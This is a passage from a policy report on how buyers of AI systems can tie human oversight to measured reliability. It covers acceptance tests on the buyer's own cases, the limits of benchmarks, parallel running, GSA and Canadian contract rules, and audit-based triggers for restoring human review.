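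Counting clinicians may also have been the wrong way to measure use of the disclosures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the main readers were the hospital teams that buy and govern software. If one purchasing manager reads that a tool has no outside test results and arranges a local test, thousands of patients may benefit. However, the commenters could not show how often this happened, so the evidence that buyers used the disclosures is also thin.

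A 2023 survey, conducted before the rule took effect, suggests that many hospitals had staff who could have used the information. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that about 65% of the hospitals surveyed used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own data. The other 39% had the most to gain from better information, but they may also have been the least likely to have staff who would read it.

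A hospital that reads everything a vendor discloses still needs results from its own cases. WISeR, a pilot programme in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments, illustrates the value of such results. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human clinical review. People approved about 220 of every 380 requests that the AI did not. Some of these may have been unclear cases that the AI correctly referred to a person, rather than errors. But all 220 would have been refused if officials had removed the reviewers and treated every unapproved request as a denial.

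### Too costly or too weak

Vendors' best argument against the American rule was that it covered too few companies. A vendor of certified record software had to disclose how its predictive tools worked, while a technology company that sold a similar tool separately did not. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the authority to hold them all to the same rule. This unfairness could also be a reason to extend the duty to the other companies, but other agencies or Congress would have had to act.

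The vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed several of the final rule's changes. The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, or $108.1 million a year. That total includes many changes unrelated to AI, so it does not show whether the source attributes cost more than they were worth.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving the EU more time. The EU said it delayed partly because the compliance burden was heavier than it had expected. High compliance costs can also weaken oversight if a small deployer spends money on paperwork that it could have spent on reviewers.

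Other critics think requiring human oversight can do harm by making a flawed system look safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people often cannot perform the oversight these policies prescribe. Green would require a government agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. Michigan would have had trouble meeting that standard, because so many of its investigators' fraud findings were wrong. The AI Act requires vendors to design for effective oversight, but it does not require a deployer such as the retailer to test whether its recruiters catch the tool's mistakes.

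Some American protections will remain after 28 December. The Food and Drug Administration reviews tools that count as medical devices, and a federal rule prohibits discrimination by hospitals that use decision-support software. Pieces's settlement with Texas still requires the company to explain any error rate it advertises. But according to Nonalgorithmic, the device reviews do not cover many predictive tools in patient records, and hospitals that want the 31 source attributes for those tools will have to ask for them in their contracts.

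## Procurement terms that tie oversight to measured reliability

A contract can give a buyer a count of the system's failures on the buyer's own cases, which the disclosure rules do not provide. It can also specify in advance how human review will change if that count is high or low.

### An acceptance test on the buyer's own cases

In an acceptance test, the buyer runs the system on a random sample of recent cases and compares its answers with the right ones, which people have worked out. The system has to reach an agreed standard before the buyer pays for it. The buyer draws the sample because the vendor might choose easy cases.

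The vendor should not see the sample in advance either. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, requires US federal agencies to use data they have defined themselves when they independently evaluate an AI system. The vendor should not have access to the data, which should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use.

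If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets all *n* cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it does, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, or about 3/*n*. A buyer therefore needs about 300 cases without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to support 0.1%.

A deployer making a staffing decision should test against its break-even failure rate, which may be easier to meet than the vendor's claim. The deployer in the running example handles 100,000 cases a month, pays $4 per check and breaks even at 2.5%, so 120 clean cases would be enough to justify dropping review if its reviewers caught every failure. Because they catch only 80%, the deployer should divide by 0.8 and require 150 clean cases, which would cost $600 to check. A system that really fails 5% of the time would have about one chance in 450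 of passing.

A test that allows no failures can reject good systems. A system that fails in 0.5% of cases, half the claimed 1%, would still probably fail at least once in 300 cases. A larger test can allow a few failures and still support the same claim. The table assumes that the checkers find every failure.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed to support a 1% claim | Chance that a system with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
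|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,050 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,700 | 76% |

An honest vendor should therefore want the larger test, which would cost this buyer $6,800. The contract also has to limit retries. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test on a single attempt, but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Each retry needs new cases, or the vendor can fix the system just for the cases it got wrong.

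### Why a benchmark score is no substitute

A vendor may offer a published benchmark score in place of a test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, was once the standard benchmark for AI coding tools. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

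OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, so the models must have seen them in training, which inflates scores. A buyer cannot tell from a score of 80% which error is larger.

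In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Some tests were so weak that incomplete solutions passed. Coding models improved greatly over this period, but a buyer who followed the February advice would have been comparing products with a faulty benchmark.

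Benchmarks can help a buyer choose which products to test, but even a flawless benchmark measures performance on other people's tasks, so it cannot show how often a product will fail on the buyer's own invoices or benefit claims. The buyer's own test also becomes unreliable if the buyer lets vendors train on its cases, as happened with public benchmarks.

### Parallel running

Parallel running means operating the old process and the new system side by side and comparing their results. Suppose staff and software both process the deployer's 100,000 cases for a month and disagree on 6,000. Having someone examine every disagreement, at $4 each, would cost $24,000. Keeping the old process going costs more, but a deployer that still employs its staff is already paying for that.

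Staff and software can both be wrong when they agree. Michigan's investigators followed the same logic trees as MiDAS, so a parallel run there would have shown the two agreeing on many false fraud findings. An independent reviewer also needs to examine a sample of the cases on which staff and software agree.

Parallel running has to last long enough to include the difficult periods. For a payroll system, that means a year-end and a round of retroactive pay. For a call centre, it means the busiest months. Phoenix's executives cancelled even a pilot with one department to protect the launch date. If the contract had required a fixed period of parallel running, they would at least have had to renegotiate that term.

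### The human intervention rate

A system can pass both kinds of test because the vendor's workers are doing the work, as they did for Presto. The buyer should therefore require the vendor to disclose the human intervention rate, which is the share of cases in which a person entered or changed the result. The rate should be reported separately for the vendor's workers and the deployer's. The buyer should also require notice before the vendor withdraws its workers.

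The buyer can check the disclosed intervention rate by running part of the acceptance test with the vendor's workers disconnected. The buyer also needs an audit, because a low rate doesn't prove that the system is reliable. People may have stopped checking its work.

### Model changes and logs

Acceptance test results apply only to the model version tested, which the vendor may later replace. The GSA, the US government's purchasing agency, addressed this in a contract clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. Before replacing a model, a contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to let the government use the new version alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy much of the clause.

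Whether that is long enough depends on the size of the test. At $40 an hour, a $4 check takes six minutes, so one person can check 300 cases in 30 hours and finish within either 15 or 30 days. A 3,000-case test takes 300 hours, so the buyer would need two full-time checkers to finish in 30 days or four to finish in 15.

The contractor must also report a change that materially degrades performance within seven days of identifying it. The deadline doesn't protect the buyer if the contractor never checks for such changes, and a contractor that tests less will have less to report.

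Many vendors build their products on another company's model and do not control when it changes. The GSA clause requires these vendors to pass on the model company's notice within five business days and use their best efforts to provide the successor. Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic retired on 30 November 2026 after 61 days' notice. Vought encourages agencies to make vendors return to the previous version if a new one performs badly, but vendors cannot do this once the previous version has been retired, and the buyer may then need people who can do the work.

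For AI agents, the GSA clause also requires a summary of the recorded steps, the sources consulted and access by human reviewers. According to Zava, the clause includes a warning that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The requirement covers only what the system already records, so a buyer should ask for a sample log during the trial and look for gaps. For the buyer to measure oversight, the log also has to record what the reviewer did with each output.

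### A monthly audit

After dropping full review, the deployer in the example can still check a random 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly cases for $4,000, which is 1% of the cost of checking them all. If the real failure rate is 5%, the sample contains about 50 failures and reviewers find about 40. If the rate is 1%, they find about 8.

These results differ enough to support a rule. At the break-even rate of 2.5%, reviewers would find about 20 failures, so the deployer could agree to restore full review whenever they find more than 20 in an audit. A system with a 1% failure rate would trigger this by chance less than once in 1,000 months, and one with a 5% rate would fail to trigger it about as rarely. A rate of 3% is harder to detect. Reviewers would find 24 failures on average, but in about one month in four they would find 20 or fewer, and the deployer would keep losing $80,000 a month until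 a later audit turned up more than 20.

Sampling doesn't work for failures that are rare and very expensive. Suppose one case in 50,000 sends $500,000 to a fraudster, and the deployer has about two such cases a month. Reviewing every case costs $400,000 a month and prevents an average of $800,000 in losses, but the monthly audit has a 2% chance of including at least one of the fraudulent cases. The break-even rate for this kind of failure is 1 in 100,000, so the deployer would need at least 300,000 cases without such a failure, or three months of its full caseload, to show that it could safely stop checking.

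Limiting the damage directly is better. The deployer can send every payment above a certain amount to a person, or require approval before the software pays a new account. It can also build test cases that imitate the dangerous ones. If the software stops all 300 forged invoices in a test, it probably lets through fewer than 1% of similar forgeries, but the test doesn't cover types of fraud that nobody thought to include.

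### When fallback staff can leave

The deployer can also use the audit to decide when it is safe to reduce staff. If reviewers find 12 or fewer failures in 1,000 cases, the 95% upper limit on the real failure rate is below 2.5%, even allowing for the failures they miss. The deployer could keep its full staff until three monthly audits in a row, including one in the busiest season, meet that standard. A system that fails 1% of the time would meet the standard in about 94% of months.

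If the vendor's 1% claim is true, each month of unnecessary review costs the deployer $240,000, but dropping review when the real rate is 5% loses $400,000 a month. A manager who couldn't test the system would do better on average by cutting review at once if they were more than 62.5% sure of the claim. But a week's delay costs only about $55,000 if the claim is true, and checking a few hundred cases in that week would usually show whether the rate is nearer 1% or 5%. The longer wait is easier to justify where seasonal changes matter or where trained staff would be hard to replace.

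Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may suspend its use of a model at any time. An earlier draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A buyer that has kept nobody who can do the work may be unable to use a right to suspend or cancel immediately. Schools that cancelled with Evolv, for example, asked to keep its scanners for the time being.

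The rule on fallback staff binds the buyer more than the vendor, so a buyer in a hurry can waive it. Tying part of the vendor's fee to the audit results would give the vendor a reason to want the audits done. Someone outside the project should also have to approve the release of staff, because the project's managers may have a savings target.

### What governments require

The US rules contain several of these terms, but with many qualifications.

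| Term | Vought's 2025 memorandum | GSA's 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the buyer's own cases | Required before purchase "to the greatest extent practicable" | The government may run its own automated tests on the live system |
| Human intervention rate | Not mentioned | A record of reviewers' access, if the system keeps one |
| Model changes | Agencies should consider asking for notice of new features | 15 or 30 days to test a new version, with reasonable efforts |
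| Right to stop | Agencies should set criteria for ending use, where practicable | Suspension at any time |
| Fallback staff until a target is met | Not mentioned | Not among the published summaries of its terms |

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. It applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data.

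A companion memorandum on agencies' use of AI requires them to treat a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies must test such a system before use, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, points out that small pilot projects are exempt and that an agency's head of AI can waive requirements more easily than under the previous administration. The memorandum's definition of AI also excludes software robots and other programs that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a federal copy of MiDAS.

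Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers rule-based systems. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

A major advantage of the Canadian rule is that vendors cannot lower the oversight requirement by claiming 99.9% accuracy, because that claim does not make a wrongful penalty easier to reverse. But the required level of human involvement does not rise when a system proves unreliable. A low-impact system can run without direct human involvement whether it fails in 0.1% or 10% of cases. At the upper levels, a person who approves everything could satisfy the rule's wording. Combining the two approaches would help, with impact setting the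 minimum oversight and measured failures adding to it.

European public buyers can use the EU's voluntary model contract clauses for AI, updated in 2025. The clauses turn many of the AI Act's duties, including those on accuracy, logs and human oversight, into promises by the vendor. A city that signs them now can enforce those promises before the Act's duties apply in December 2027. The UK government's AI Playbook, also from 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages but sets no failure rate at which that control must increase.

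### Whether agencies comply

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 of them about their compliance and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had complied and had paused or ended uses that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from full use. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring rules were unfinished and the independent review had not taken place.

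Other agencies reclassified AI uses as not high-impact, which removed the requirements. The Department of Energy did this for two uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot. This may have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom used for important decisions. Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments had published no update.

The high-impact category may also be shrinking for hiring, which the EU treats as high-risk. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the US government's personnel agency thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. But if recruiters usually accept the software's advice, that advice can determine who gets a job even though the software officially only supports the decision.

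Compliance with earlier federal AI policies was also patchy. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the required actions. After a September 2025 deadline for publishing compliance plans, FedScoop found roughly 20 plans across 22 agencies. All this evidence concerns documents, and a completed field does not show how many cases an agency tested, how many failures it found or whether it kept enough reviewers. The GSA clause is too recent for anyone to know how often agencies will use their right to test.

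### Cost, bargaining power and secrecy

Testing a vendor's claim can be expensive. In the running example it is cheap because a clerk can check a case in six minutes. If each case needed an hour from a specialist paid $200, a 300-case test would cost $60,000. A buyer can still argue that a claim too expensive to test does not justify dismissing reviewers. The test also adds little cost while reviewers are still checking every case, because they only have to record what they find.

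This helps small buyers most. A firm with 500 cases a month spends $2,000 a month to check them all at $4 each. It can collect 300 results from ordinary work in less than three weeks. If it never collects 3,000, it loses little by continuing to check.

Small buyers have more trouble getting notice periods, logs and intervention rates from a large vendor. Zava warns private companies not to assume they have the GSA's bargaining power. Small buyers could purchase through a shared contract or ask for the terms the vendor has already accepted from the government. To test the product on their own cases, they usually need only a trial account from the vendor.

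Demanding terms might also drive vendors away. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks parts of the GSA clause could "hamper technology companies from participating" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Palantir had wanted the GSA to withdraw the rule entirely. But the main complaints reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) were about the treatment of open-source AI and a requirement for "unbiased" models, so they are poor evidence that vendors would refuse a performance test.

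Vendors have a legitimate interest in protecting their code and training methods. An acceptance test does not threaten these, because the buyer needs only the system's outputs. An intervention rate is a single number, though it may embarrass the vendor. Vought forbids contracts that stop an agency from sharing test results internally but does not require the agency to publish them. The lack of a publication requirement protects vendors but makes outside buyers repeat tests that an agency has already run.

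### Staff who stay but stop checking

A rule that keeps fallback staff in their jobs may not preserve oversight. The accountants at AccComp kept their jobs for seven years while their skills faded. Reviewers who find only one failure in every hundred cases may also stop expecting failures.

The contract should therefore set a reliability target for human reviewers too. Each month, the deployer can add 50 cases with known errors to the reviewers' work and correct them before they do harm. If reviewers catch 40, their estimated catch rate is 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 90%. If they catch only 20, the break-even failure rate doubles to 5%, and the deployer has to improve the checking or find another safeguard. Reviewers should know about the tests, and managers should first use the results to find out whether reviewers have enough time.

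When fallback staff practise without the system, the deployer should also measure how many cases they can complete. If 20 people can each complete 40 cases a day, they can handle 800 of the roughly 4,500 that arrive each working day. Management then knows that an outage would leave more than four-fifths of each day's cases undone, and can decide whether to train more people or accept the delay.
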